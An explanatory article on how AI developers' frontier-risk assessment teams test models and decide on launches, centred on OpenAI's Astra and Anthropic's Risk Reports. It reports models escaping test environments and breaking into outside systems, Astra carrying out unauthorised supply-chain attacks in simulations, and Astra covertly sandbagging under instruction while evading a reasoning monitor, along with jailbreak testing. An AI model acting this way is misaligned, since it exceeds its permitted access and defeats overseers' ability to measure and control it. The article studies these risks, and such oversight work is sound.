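# Preparedness and frontier-risk assessment teams at AI developers

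## What do frontier-risk assessment teams do?

A frontier-risk assessment team works out whether an AI company's most capable models could contribute to a catastrophe, and puts its conclusion in writing before the company decides whether to launch them. "Frontier" models are general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. The catastrophes include a small group obtaining a biological weapon, a large cyberattack, and a model escaping its developer's control. OpenAI calls its team Preparedness. Other companies use different names, and they vary in how much of this work they assign to a single team.

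The company's safety framework determines what the team has to do. This published policy sets out the severe risks the company tracks and what the company will do when a model reaches certain levels of ability. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes "if-then commitments" as a key part of these frameworks. Under these commitments, the developer takes a given set of precautions if a model turns out to have a given dangerous ability.

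### The basic terms in one example

A developer worried that its next model might help an amateur make a biological weapon can set a capability threshold, a written description of the point at which it would have to act. The threshold might be that the model gives someone who has taken an introductory biology course enough help to produce a known biological agent.

To find out whether the model has reached the threshold, the company runs capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something dangerous or help someone else do it. Some are written questions for the model. Others look more like experiments, in which novices attempt parts of the task with and without the model's help and the testers compare how far they get. Anthropic ran trials with novices on its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and also tested how well the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, according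 to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). (METR is a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models.)

A low score can mislead, because the model may have the knowledge but refuse to answer, or the testers may have asked badly. Elicitation means drawing out everything the model can do, through better prompts, added tools or further training. In the biology example, testers could use a version of the model that has not been trained to refuse and has had extra training on the subject. Without elicitation, the company learns how the model responds to ordinary requests but little about what a determined user could get from it.

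If the model crosses the threshold, the developer needs safeguards. It can train the model to refuse, run classifiers (separate programs that screen for dangerous content), watch accounts for suspicious patterns, limit access to vetted customers, and tighten security to prevent theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make it work). Some people will still get past these safeguards, and the risk that remains is called the residual risk. It can be lower for a very capable model with strong safeguards than for a weaker model with none. The team writes a risk determination, which is its conclusion about which threshold the model has reached and whether the safeguards suffice.

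Testing often doesn't settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers could not rule out that further testing would show that a new model had crossed one, so they applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. A team therefore often has to state in its determination what it could not rule out.

### The four core tasks

Frontier-risk assessment teams mainly track risk categories, commission tests, write risk determinations and maintain their company's risk framework. OpenAI (2023) described these duties in unusual detail in the first version of its *Preparedness Framework*, dated December 18, 2023. OpenAI has since changed both the team and the framework, but the original list is still a good guide to the job.

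The Preparedness team tracked risks in four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, which covered a model's ability to replicate itself or do AI research unaided. Each category was rated low, medium, high or critical. In cybersecurity, a model reached "medium" if it made attackers markedly more productive at key tasks, for example by more than halving the time they needed. It reached "critical" if, equipped with tools, it could find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity, across all software projects, with no human help. The team kept a scorecard of models' ratings, checked that the lines between levels still made sense, and looked for "unknown unknowns", dangers that fell outside all four categories. Tracking also included forecasting, because some protections, especially better security, take so long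 to build that work on them has to start before a model is finished.

The team designed and ran evaluations to provide evidence for the scorecard. OpenAI promised to run them before, during and after training, and whenever "effective compute" (a measure of training effort that usually counts better algorithms as well as more computing power) more than doubled. The team was to apply the same tests to two versions of a model. The first had no safeguards and, where useful, had extra training for the particular kind of misuse being tested. OpenAI called the result "pre-mitigation" risk and used it to decide how much security the model needed. The second had its safeguards in place, and its result was called "post-mitigation" risk, which is close to residual risk. The team also collected results from outside testers and reports of actual misuse, drew on specialists elsewhere in the company, and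 worked with another team to arrange third-party audits.

A risk-assessment team has to judge whether a score on a set of hacking exercises amounts to "medium" or "high" risk. Under OpenAI's December 2023 rules, a model could be released to users only if its post-mitigation score was medium or below, and developed further only if that score was high or below. The Preparedness team asked the security, policy and safety research teams to recommend protective measures, then prepared a monthly report with the evidence, its forecasts and its own recommendations. If a severe risk appeared suddenly, the team could ask for a fast-track review. OpenAI acknowledged in the same document that its thresholds were "speculative" and expected to revise them.

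The fourth task is revising the framework. Anyone at OpenAI who wanted to change the framework needed a case for it, with the proposed new text and the evidence for and against. Rewording a threshold changes which models trigger the stronger safeguards. Revisions are also frequent. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023, five of them from 2026.

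### Who assesses, who advises and who decides

At OpenAI in 2023, the Preparedness team assessed models but did not approve or block them. A separate Safety Advisory Group, with members from across the company, weighed the team's evidence and recommended what to do. The chief executive, or a person the chief executive named, made the decision, which the board of directors could review and reverse. Press reports and company statements often blur these roles, which can give readers the impression that the assessment team makes the decision.

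The advisers, whom leadership appointed, had no veto. OpenAI stated that leadership could decide without them, so that the group could not delay a launch by withholding its advice. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade AI companies, still recommended that OpenAI remove leadership's power to override the group.

When an OpenAI employee posting as leopold announced the new team on the Effective Altruism Forum in October 2023, a reader asked what would happen if the team concluded that OpenAI should stop its research on artificial general intelligence, and whether senior management would listen. The same reader later complained of having had no answer. The December framework gave a formal answer, which was that the team could make the case and leadership would decide. Evidence beyond this formal structure is needed to establish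 whether leaders act on such advice.

A frontier-risk assessment team judges how dangerous a particular model is and whether the protections around it are good enough. Its role also differs from that of AI safety researchers, who look for ways to make models safer, such as training methods that keep a model's behaviour in line with what people intend.

OpenAI made the same distinction when it set up Preparedness. In an update for the UK's AI Safety Summit, OpenAI (2023) said its Superalignment team would research how to align systems much smarter than people, its Safety Systems team would build protections for deployed models, and Preparedness would "identify, track and prepare for" severe risks. In practice, research and risk assessment sometimes overlap, since good evaluations take research to build.

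### How the function arose

AI developers were testing models for dangerous capabilities before they had dedicated teams for it. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI had outside specialists test whether it could help with weapons and hacking. It also gave early access to the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluations group later became METR, to test whether the model could copy itself and gather resources. Early versions could not do so effectively. OpenAI and Microsoft also had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which had to approve the release of any model above a certain level of capability. GPT-4 was the first such model. The board had no say over decisions made before deployment, such as whether to train a model of a given size.

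METR proposed standing policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September, under the name Responsible Scaling Policy. Williams and Freund recount in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company defined capability levels, set required protections for each, and committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the protections in place in time (it dropped the pause commitment in February 2026). The first policy also included a promise to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer to oversee it.

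OpenAI announced its team the following month, headed by Aleksander Madry. OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* made the team responsible for testing models and for developing and maintaining the company's policy, so the same staff would write the rules and apply them. OpenAI deliberately avoided the word "scaling" because a model can become much more capable through better algorithms without becoming much larger, and the company wanted its framework to cover that case too. Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

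In the same month the practice spread well beyond these three companies. On May 21, 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen developers from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to the text in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each signatory would

- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated;
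- check how close its models were to those thresholds;
- continue to develop and deploy a model only if it judged that residual risk would stay below them, and in the extreme case not develop or deploy the model at all;
- publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France held in February 2025.

The commitments were voluntary and carried no penalty for breaking them. For staffing, companies promised only to assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources", and could decide whether that meant a dedicated team, a committee or a few extra duties for existing employees.

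### How many developers have frameworks

METR counted twelve developers with published frameworks in December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Williams and Freund gave the same total in March 2026. By then four more companies had joined the original sixteen signatories, so twelve of the twenty had kept their promise to publish. Among the others, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Mistral AI, Inflection AI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI as having published no such framework. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on devices.

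The total of twelve safety frameworks makes the field look slightly better than it is, because the documents differ so much. METR found capability thresholds in nine of them and a commitment to full elicitation in only seven. Cohere and NVIDIA focus more on risks in particular areas of use than on catastrophe. A company can therefore have a safety framework that gives an assessment team little to assess.

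Several prominent developers still had no frontier-risk framework in mid-2026. The Future of Life Institute told Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) to publish full frameworks. Z.ai has since helped write *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), but this is general guidance for developers whose models anyone can download, not a policy that binds Z.ai.

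A company can publish a framework without having a dedicated team. Bengio and colleagues describe how NVIDIA spreads the work across the company according to a model's risk score, from one to five. For the lowest scores, engineering teams document the evaluation results themselves. A model that scores four needs a detailed risk assessment and approval from the head of the business unit. At five, the approval must come from an independent committee, such as NVIDIA's AI ethics committee. Alibaba Cloud, which has no framework, divides its safety work between the group that builds its Qwen models and a company-wide security team. At companies like these, "the frontier-risk assessment team" means whoever does the assessing, and outsiders may struggle to identify them.

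## How do test results become a launch decision?

After testing a model and before launching it, developers separately judge how dangerous it is and whether its safeguards are strong enough for that level of danger. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of the company's safety framework, explains how staff make both judgements. Other developers use a similar process. Google DeepMind (2025) describes early-warning tests, then a fuller assessment, then an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. OpenAI's procedure had its hardest public trial in August and September 2026, when the company applied it to Astra, the first model it placed at the framework's highest risk level.

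### From threat model to launch

The work starts with a threat model, an account of who could cause severe harm with a model's help and how they would do it. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The company sets thresholds for a type of ability only if testers can measure it and it could plausibly lead to such a harm. The harm must also be impossible to cause with the tools available in about 2021, and its effects must be immediate or irreversible. In 2025, OpenAI decided that persuasion didn't meet these criteria and dropped it from its framework.

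Developers set capability thresholds for each threat model. OpenAI uses two, "High" and "Critical". A High model makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by giving novices real help in making a known biological agent. A Critical model creates a new kind of danger. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also requires them during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

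Nobody can safely test whether a novice would succeed in making a weapon, so most tests measure a skill needed to make one. OpenAI runs a set of inexpensive automated tests on every model the framework covers. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score the company sets in advance as a sign that the model may have crossed the capability threshold. One biology test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has 322 questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong. Human virologists averaged 22%. OpenAI set the indicative threshold at 31%, its estimate of an 80th-percentile expert's score, and Astra scored 56%.

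If the automated tests are inconclusive, the team can turn to what OpenAI calls "deep dives", such as attempts by specialists to get dangerous help from the model, laboratory studies, or work by external assessors. These take far more resources, so OpenAI doesn't run all of them on every model. The results of the automated tests go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a group from across the company that advises leadership. The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for a deep dive. It is supposed to weigh all the evidence, including how well the tests were built, so a score above the indicative threshold doesn't by itself prove that the model has crossed the threshold.

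Staff assess the safeguards in a separate report. They list the ways the harm could come about in this particular launch, match each one to safeguards, and report how well those safeguards work and how much risk remains. The advisory group can recommend the launch, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them too weak and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. It also considers what people can already do with other companies' models.

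The safeguards have to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that this standard is nearly empty, because sufficiently minimising the risk would be the right standard for any capability at any level. The objection is a good one. OpenAI asks staff to choose a measure of effectiveness for each safeguard and a score it has to reach, but the framework gives no general figure for how much residual risk is too much.

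OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, as it did under the 2023 framework. After launch, staff watch for signs that the safeguards are failing and for new ways to draw more capability out of the model. Either can reopen the assessment.

### Why a low score is more informative than a high one

Proxy tests measure skills that a dangerous model would need but a harmless one might also have. For example, a model that can't work out on paper why an experiment failed is unlikely to coach a beginner through making a pathogen, but one that can might still be useless for the rest of the job. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, says that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that a high score doesn't establish that it has.

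Failing a proxy test can be much stronger evidence than passing it, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models are over a biology threshold, and that 98 of them pass the test. The questions are too easy to screen out all the harmless models, so 360 of the other 900 pass as well. Only about one in five of the 458 models that pass is dangerous. Among the 542 that fail, two are dangerous, which is fewer than one in 250. A team can therefore be fairly confident that a model that fails is below the threshold, but a pass mainly shows that the team needs a better test.

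That confidence depends on the testers having seen the model's best performance. In the same invented example, suppose a model scores 52, and better prompts and tools tend to add up to 12 points in the months after testing. A determined user might then raise its score to 64, so the team can't conclude that the model falls short. A model that scored 35 would still fall short even with all 12 points added.

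OpenAI treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. Its testers are supposed to use the highest settings and the best supporting software, but people outside the company will have more time and, eventually, better tools.

Refusals make low scores harder to interpret. One biology test given to Astra had 60 questions on practical knowledge that people pick up only by working in a laboratory, with an indicative threshold of 80%. Astra scored 63%, but it had refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. The real figure lies somewhere between the two. OpenAI relied on the higher one, which is the right choice for a team that wants to rule out a dangerous capability.

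### How "cannot rule out" became a trigger

A model often does too well on the cheap tests for the team to rule out that it has crossed a threshold, while the expensive tests that might show whether it has are unfinished or don't exist. OpenAI has treated some models as over a threshold for this reason, even when it had no direct evidence that they had crossed it. If the company is wrong, some users put up with restrictions they didn't need, but waiting for better evidence might mean releasing a dangerous model without the safeguards it needs, which could contribute to a catastrophe.

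Astra scored above the indicative threshold on three of the four biology tests for High, but OpenAI suspected that two of those three had become too easy to be useful. On the fourth test, Astra scored 41%, or 45% with refusals counted as correct, below the 54% threshold. One low score was not enough to rule out High, so OpenAI treated the model as High as a precaution. It added that laboratory studies might still change the conclusion.

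This kind of precaution makes the "High" label less informative. As models improve, they pass all the tests that are easy to run, and "High" can then mean only that the company has no test left that a model would fail.

OpenAI ruled out the Critical level for biology because Astra scored below the threshold on all four tests the company now uses for that level. But three of those tests were new, and the company called all four thresholds preliminary. It had set them partly through internal discussion and the opinions of outside experts. If a threshold is too high, the team can rule out a real danger, so choosing one takes as much judgement as interpreting the score.

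### Astra and the Critical cyber threshold

A model can meet OpenAI's 2025 definition of Critical in cybersecurity in either of two ways. The first is to use tools to find flaws and develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels", without human help, in many hardened, real-world critical systems. (A zero-day is a flaw unknown to the software's makers, an exploit is a working way to take advantage of a flaw, and a hardened system has extra defences.) The second is to "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a broad goal.

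On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), staff had come to that view the night before, after a few days of internal tests and some expert assessments. Although testing was still going on, the company began to treat the model as Critical. It tightened security around Astra, paused any internal work on it that didn't meet the new requirements, and extended its monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* quoted a White House official who confirmed that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay the release.

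The framework gave staff little guidance on Critical models. In 2025, OpenAI had written that it would "halt further development" of such a model until it had specified the safeguards and security the model needed. It had also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the revision as a plan. OpenAI was therefore working out the standard for Critical models when it already had a model that might be one. It also read "halt" fairly narrowly, since Astra work that met the new security requirements could continue.

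### The order of the pauses

Some of the pauses had begun before August 7. In July, other OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Drawing on the August 18 post and on OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, the order was roughly this:

1. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any job where they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It brought the jobs back one by one under new controls.
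2. It paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. This included some of Astra's training. Smaller-scale work then continued under stricter rules.
3. After the August 7 finding, it paused Astra work that fell short of the new security requirements. A significant number of these jobs were still on hold on August 18, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to the new systems first.
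4. It held back some larger reinforcement-learning runs, meant for future versions of Astra, for longer. It restarted the large frontier run on August 28. On September 1 it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety concerns, and that the framework had committed the company to a pause at the Critical level. OpenAI links the two-week pause to the Hugging Face incident. The risk assessment's finding about Astra led more directly to the third step, the pause on work that didn't meet the new security requirements.

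### What the Critical designation rested on

OpenAI had initially said it could not rule out that Astra met the Critical threshold. On September 1, it concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, and it released the model two days later.

Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench is the easiest result to quote but the weakest evidence. The benchmark tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in a widely used browser component into working attacks. OpenAI acknowledged that the score might be inflated, because Astra's training data could have included descriptions of those flaws. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given but succeeded with a different published flaw that it recalled.

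Staff built a second set from 20 serious flaws made public after Astra's training data ends, so Astra couldn't have memorised the answers. Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, while writing much less text. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. This is stronger evidence, although the flaws all came from one browser component.

The expert assessments matched the wording of the threshold most closely. OpenAI's specialists gave Astra a goal, source code and standard tools, and asked it to break into a widely used browser and an operating system. They supervised it for safety and checked its results, but were not allowed to offer ideas or steer it away from dead ends. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks, taking less than 12 hours for the operating system and 29 for the browser. The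 specialists then discovered that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to that version.

The external assessor's results were more mixed. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The success rate on challenges rated "hard" rose from 17% to 39%. But neither model solved any challenges in the top group, and Astra never succeeded against a fully hardened target.

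These results don't plainly satisfy the wording of the threshold, which calls for success against "many" hardened systems and at "all severity levels". In the expert assessments, OpenAI reports full success against one browser and one operating system, and Irregular saw no success against the best-defended targets. OpenAI also gave an indicative threshold for each of its main biology tests but none in its account of the cyber tests, so the finding depended on an overall judgement. OpenAI could have cited this evidence to classify Astra as only High. It chose the more cautious reading, although it had already been applying stricter controls for more than three weeks, and the formal label delayed the launch only briefly.

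### Whether the safeguards were enough

The most prominent safeguard figure in OpenAI's September 1 post is Astra's refusal rate on a set of cyber "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get a model to give help it should refuse. Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The sample is large enough to make the improvement clear, with OpenAI's 95% confidence intervals running from about 88% to 94% for Astra and 54% to 64% for Sol.

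Other AI models had written the prompts specifically to defeat earlier OpenAI models, so those earlier models were expected to score low. Half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, which makes it less likely that Astra had just learned to recognise one attacker's style. The test covered only the model's own refusals. About one attempt in twelve got past those refusals, and OpenAI relied on other safeguards, such as classifiers and penalties for suspicious accounts, to stop them.

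Tests of the whole system went better. In ExploitBench tests, old jailbreaks no longer produced working attacks, and four outside companies found no new jailbreaks that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that got the system to help with exploits, and staff added fixes.

Much of the remaining protection comes from limiting who can use which capabilities. Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build a demonstration exploit under ordinary access and 92% under Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted security workers. The residual risk therefore depends heavily on how well OpenAI vets the people it gives greater access. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that OpenAI accepted the restrictions would hinder some legitimate defensive work.

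The final steps followed the framework. Staff wrote an internal Safeguards Report, the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation based on it, and OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. The system card contains only a summary of the report because the full version would help attackers.

### What the system card added at launch

The September 1 post had already mentioned that Astra might have seen the ExploitBench flaws in training. The card, published with the model on September 3, added most of the other qualifications: the missing protections in the first browser test, Irregular's lack of success against the best-defended targets, and the conditions behind the refusal figures. Someone who had read only the September 1 post would have thought the evidence had fewer limitations than it did.

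It also contained a finding that bears on using tests to rule out dangerous capabilities. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and to hide it. On one set of questions about dangerous knowledge, a monitor reading Astra's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly.

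Astra did this under instruction, so the experiment shows that it can sandbag but provides no evidence that it does so unprompted. Sandbagging can't explain a working attack on a browser, so this ability doesn't cast doubt on the Critical finding. It could affect the card's conclusion that Astra is below the High threshold for speeding up AI research, because that conclusion depends on the model having tried its best.

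### What an outsider could check

Outsiders can see that the threshold OpenAI applied in 2026 is worded almost the same as the one it published in 2025, so OpenAI didn't change the threshold to suit the model. Irregular's article confirms the main figures that OpenAI reported from its tests, although Irregular did the work in partnership with OpenAI.

Outsiders can't check much of the rest for now. Other researchers can run the public tests, but OpenAI obtained its published exploit scores with Daybreak Blue access, and someone with an ordinary account would run into refusals. OpenAI withheld the names of the products that Astra broke into because the flaws might still be unfixed. The makers of those products can confirm the flaws, and the public may be able to once the flaws are fixed. The advisory group's reasoning is harder to examine. According to the card, the group's recommendation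 informed the decision, but the card doesn't describe any disagreement or how much residual risk the group thought acceptable.

Release made some checks possible. On September 28, AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported that in simulations Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which compromise software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Before launch, OpenAI had found Astra better than its predecessor at staying within the limits it was given. The two sets of tests put the model in different situations, so both results could be correct. OpenAI had already added a warning to the card on September 9 that seeing no failures in its alignment tests did not establish that the model would be reliable in other settings.

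## What documents do the teams write?

Most of what outsiders know about a launch decision comes from documents the company wrote about its own model. Executives read some of these before they decide, and the public sees at most a summary of them. The company releases others directly to the public.

| Document | Writers | Main readers | Contents | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2023 scorecard | Preparedness team | Safety Advisory Group and leadership | Ratings in four risk categories, with and without safeguards | Whether to release a model or keep developing it |
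| Capability report | The developer's assessment staff | Internal advisers and executives | Test results and their weaknesses | Whether a model has crossed a threshold |
| Safeguards report | Staff who assess the protections | Internal advisers and executives | Routes to harm, the protections against each, and the residual risk | Whether the protections are good enough for a launch |
| System card or model card | The developer's staff | The public | A summary of safety tests and conclusions | None directly; it explains the launch |
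| Google DeepMind's framework report | Google DeepMind staff | The public | Full evaluation results and plans for safeguards | None directly; it explains the assessment of one model |
| Anthropic's Risk Report | Anthropic's subject experts | Executives, the board, staff and, with redactions, the public | The risk from the company's models as a whole | Whether to go on developing and deploying them |

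New laws also call for some reporting of this kind, which Anthropic handles in separate documents.

### From a scorecard to separate reports

OpenAI's 2023 scorecard summarized an assessment by rating the model twice in each of four risk categories, once with safeguards and once without. The rating without safeguards mattered for security because someone who stole the model's weights could train it to stop refusing harmful requests.

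OpenAI's 2025 framework includes one report on capabilities and another on safeguards. These leave more room for details that a rating can't show, such as how much staff trusted the tests or which safeguard brought a model down from "high" to "medium".

Anthropic made a similar division before 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required a full capability assessment if a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed, or if six months of improvements in elicitation had built up. Staff then had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold. If they couldn't, the company would treat the model as over the threshold and apply stricter protections called ASL-3 (for "AI Safety Level"). A separate safeguards assessment covered whether those protections could withstand persistent attempts at misuse and stop thieves without government backing.

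Google DeepMind publishes its full evaluation results and safeguard plans in safety reports. Its model cards summarise both, giving the conclusions with much less of the evidence.

### How a system card rules out a danger

OpenAI could support its Critical finding about Astra with working attacks. It is harder to show that a model can't do something, as Anthropic found with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The system card compared the model with an entry-level researcher at Anthropic and concluded that it could not yet do that job. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first in the series and also from February, lists the evidence:

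- Opus 4.6 solved about 21 of 45 hard software problems from a public benchmark.
- It reached or came close to the top score on most tasks in an internal set of AI research problems.
- It scored 0.613 on a second internal set. Anthropic could rule out equivalence to an entry-level researcher only below 0.6, a line based on the judgement of the person who designed the tests.
- Anthropic asked 16 technical staff whether, with better supporting tools, the model would more likely than not be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. All 16 said no.
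- The pace of improvement from model to model looked fairly steady, but Anthropic had low confidence in that estimate.

The only pass mark in this list is 0.6, and Opus 4.6 scored above it, so the conclusion depended heavily on the survey and on Anthropic's overall judgement. The survey covered only sixteen people. Even if Anthropic had picked them at random, their unanimous "no" would be compatible with about one in six of their colleagues saying yes. Some of the use they described involved earlier versions of the model. Their estimates of their productivity gains ranged from 30% to 700%, so either the model helped with some jobs far more than others or they weren't measuring the same thing.

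The survey was still useful because it covered two weaknesses that tests made of short, well-defined problems would miss. Staff reported that Opus 4.6 couldn't manage a week-long task with unclear goals and didn't know enough about the organisation to set priorities.

On February 10, Anthropic acknowledged that ruling out the threshold now took assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore decided to write a sabotage risk report for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. Sabotage here means a model misusing its access to an organisation's systems in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. The decision was sensible, because the company would do the extra safety analysis even if its judgement about the threshold was wrong.

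Two weeks later, a new version of the policy replaced the entry-level researcher threshold with a much higher one, automating or dramatically speeding up the work of large, top-tier research teams. The February Risk Report concluded from the evidence above that Opus 4.6 was below this threshold too, and rated the risk from automated research "very low".

### From one model to the whole company

Anthropic had tried out a broader kind of assessment the previous autumn. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the misalignment risk from the company's deployed models as of summer 2025 and put the risk that a model's own actions would contribute substantially to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible".

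Anthropic added regular reports to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026, and the July 2026 version requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must cover every publicly deployed model and any internal model that Anthropic judges to pose significantly more risk from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. For each threat, the company must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards. It must also explain whether the benefits of its work justify the risk and which safeguards have changed since the last report.

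The February report assesses both how much Anthropic adds to the risk that other developers already create and how much risk there would be if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. A company that looked only at the risk it adds could call its contribution small while the industry as a whole became very dangerous.

A company-wide report can cover risks unrelated to a launch. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed "Model 2", an internal model it has no plans to release. The public might never have heard of it if developers published assessments only at launch. Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, while Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released, scored 50.3%, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Model 2 hadn't been through Anthropic's full set of pre-release tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic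 ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

But periodic reports go out of date. In an earlier post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objected that three to six months is a long time when new models arrive every two months, and that no Risk Report has to be finished before a launch. The policy partly deals with this by requiring Anthropic to publish a separate analysis when it deploys a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of concluding that an internal model poses significantly more risk. Anthropic itself decides what counts as "significantly" more capable or risky.

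Holden Karnofsky, who co-wrote the pilot report, sees an advantage in reports that can't block a launch, because staff have less reason to soften them. The August report gives this argument some support, since it contained enough unflattering information that thezvi, initially sceptical of the reports, wrote that the scepticism had been wrong. Such candour helps outsiders, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on a report.

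Anthropic published the August report on August 14 but guaranteed complete coverage only up to July 15, the longest gap its policy allows. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* points out that Claude Opus 5 came out after that cut-off.

Neither of Anthropic's 2026 Risk Reports treats cyberattacks as a main threat, although the company's system cards include cyber tests. OpenAI placed Astra at its highest risk level because of its cyberattack abilities. thezvi understands the argument that cyberattacks alone may not be catastrophic enough to qualify, but thinks Anthropic needs to address them in practice. Either way, readers can't directly compare the two companies' overall conclusions.

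### How the August Risk Report reaches "low"

The longest argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August concerns misalignment. Anthropic divides it into three kinds: misalignment it already knows about, unknown misalignment that would show up in a wide range of situations ("pervasive"), and unknown misalignment that appears only in narrow conditions ("context-dependent"). The risk from each kind is

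*probability that it exists × harm expected if it does × share of that harm the safeguards fail to prevent*

and the total is the sum of the three.

Anthropic then argues that these terms are small. It claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as reasoning towards a goal without revealing it in their written reasoning. It expects little catastrophic harm from known misalignment. It considers severe pervasive misalignment very unlikely, based on experience with earlier models, its training methods and its alignment tests. It also expects little harm from context-dependent misalignment, but is less confident because testers might never create the conditions that trigger it. It argues that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm, and that the paths to catastrophe it examined are the ones that matter.

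Anthropic thought these arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low", but it chose "low" because recent incidents had made it less certain. On July 30, its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* had disclosed that Claude models reached the internet during cyber tests and broke into the real systems of three organisations.

The main claims use phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely", which leave a lot of room for interpretation. One reader might take "very unlikely" to mean a 1% chance of pervasive misalignment, and another a 5% chance. If both take "somewhat likely to be mitigated" to mean that safeguards would work 60% of the time, the first gets a 1-in-250 chance that such misalignment exists and gets past the safeguards, and the second gets 1 in 50.

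The claims also depend on one another. Anthropic accepts that if its models do have strong covert capabilities, many of the other claims fail. thezvi makes a related objection that if pervasive misalignment exists undetected, safeguards designed without knowledge of it are unlikely to stop it. thezvi also objects that the total risk could hardly have been "very low", because Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, such as someone tampering with training data, as "low". This second objection is right if that risk counts towards the total.

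Perhaps the most serious objection is about monitoring, because Anthropic relies on it to catch misbehaving models. The company found the three break-ins only in a review it began after OpenAI disclosed its own incident at Hugging Face. That record makes "low" easier to defend than "very low", and Anthropic was right to let the incidents count even though it thought its original argument still held.

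A rating can also depend on how the company words its threshold. In May 2026, Anthropic changed its threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons from models that could "significantly help" dangerous groups to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The Next Web reports that, according to the August report, Anthropic's models may give such groups significant help but don't meet the new threshold. The same evidence might have led to the opposite conclusion under the old wording.

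### What the public versions leave out

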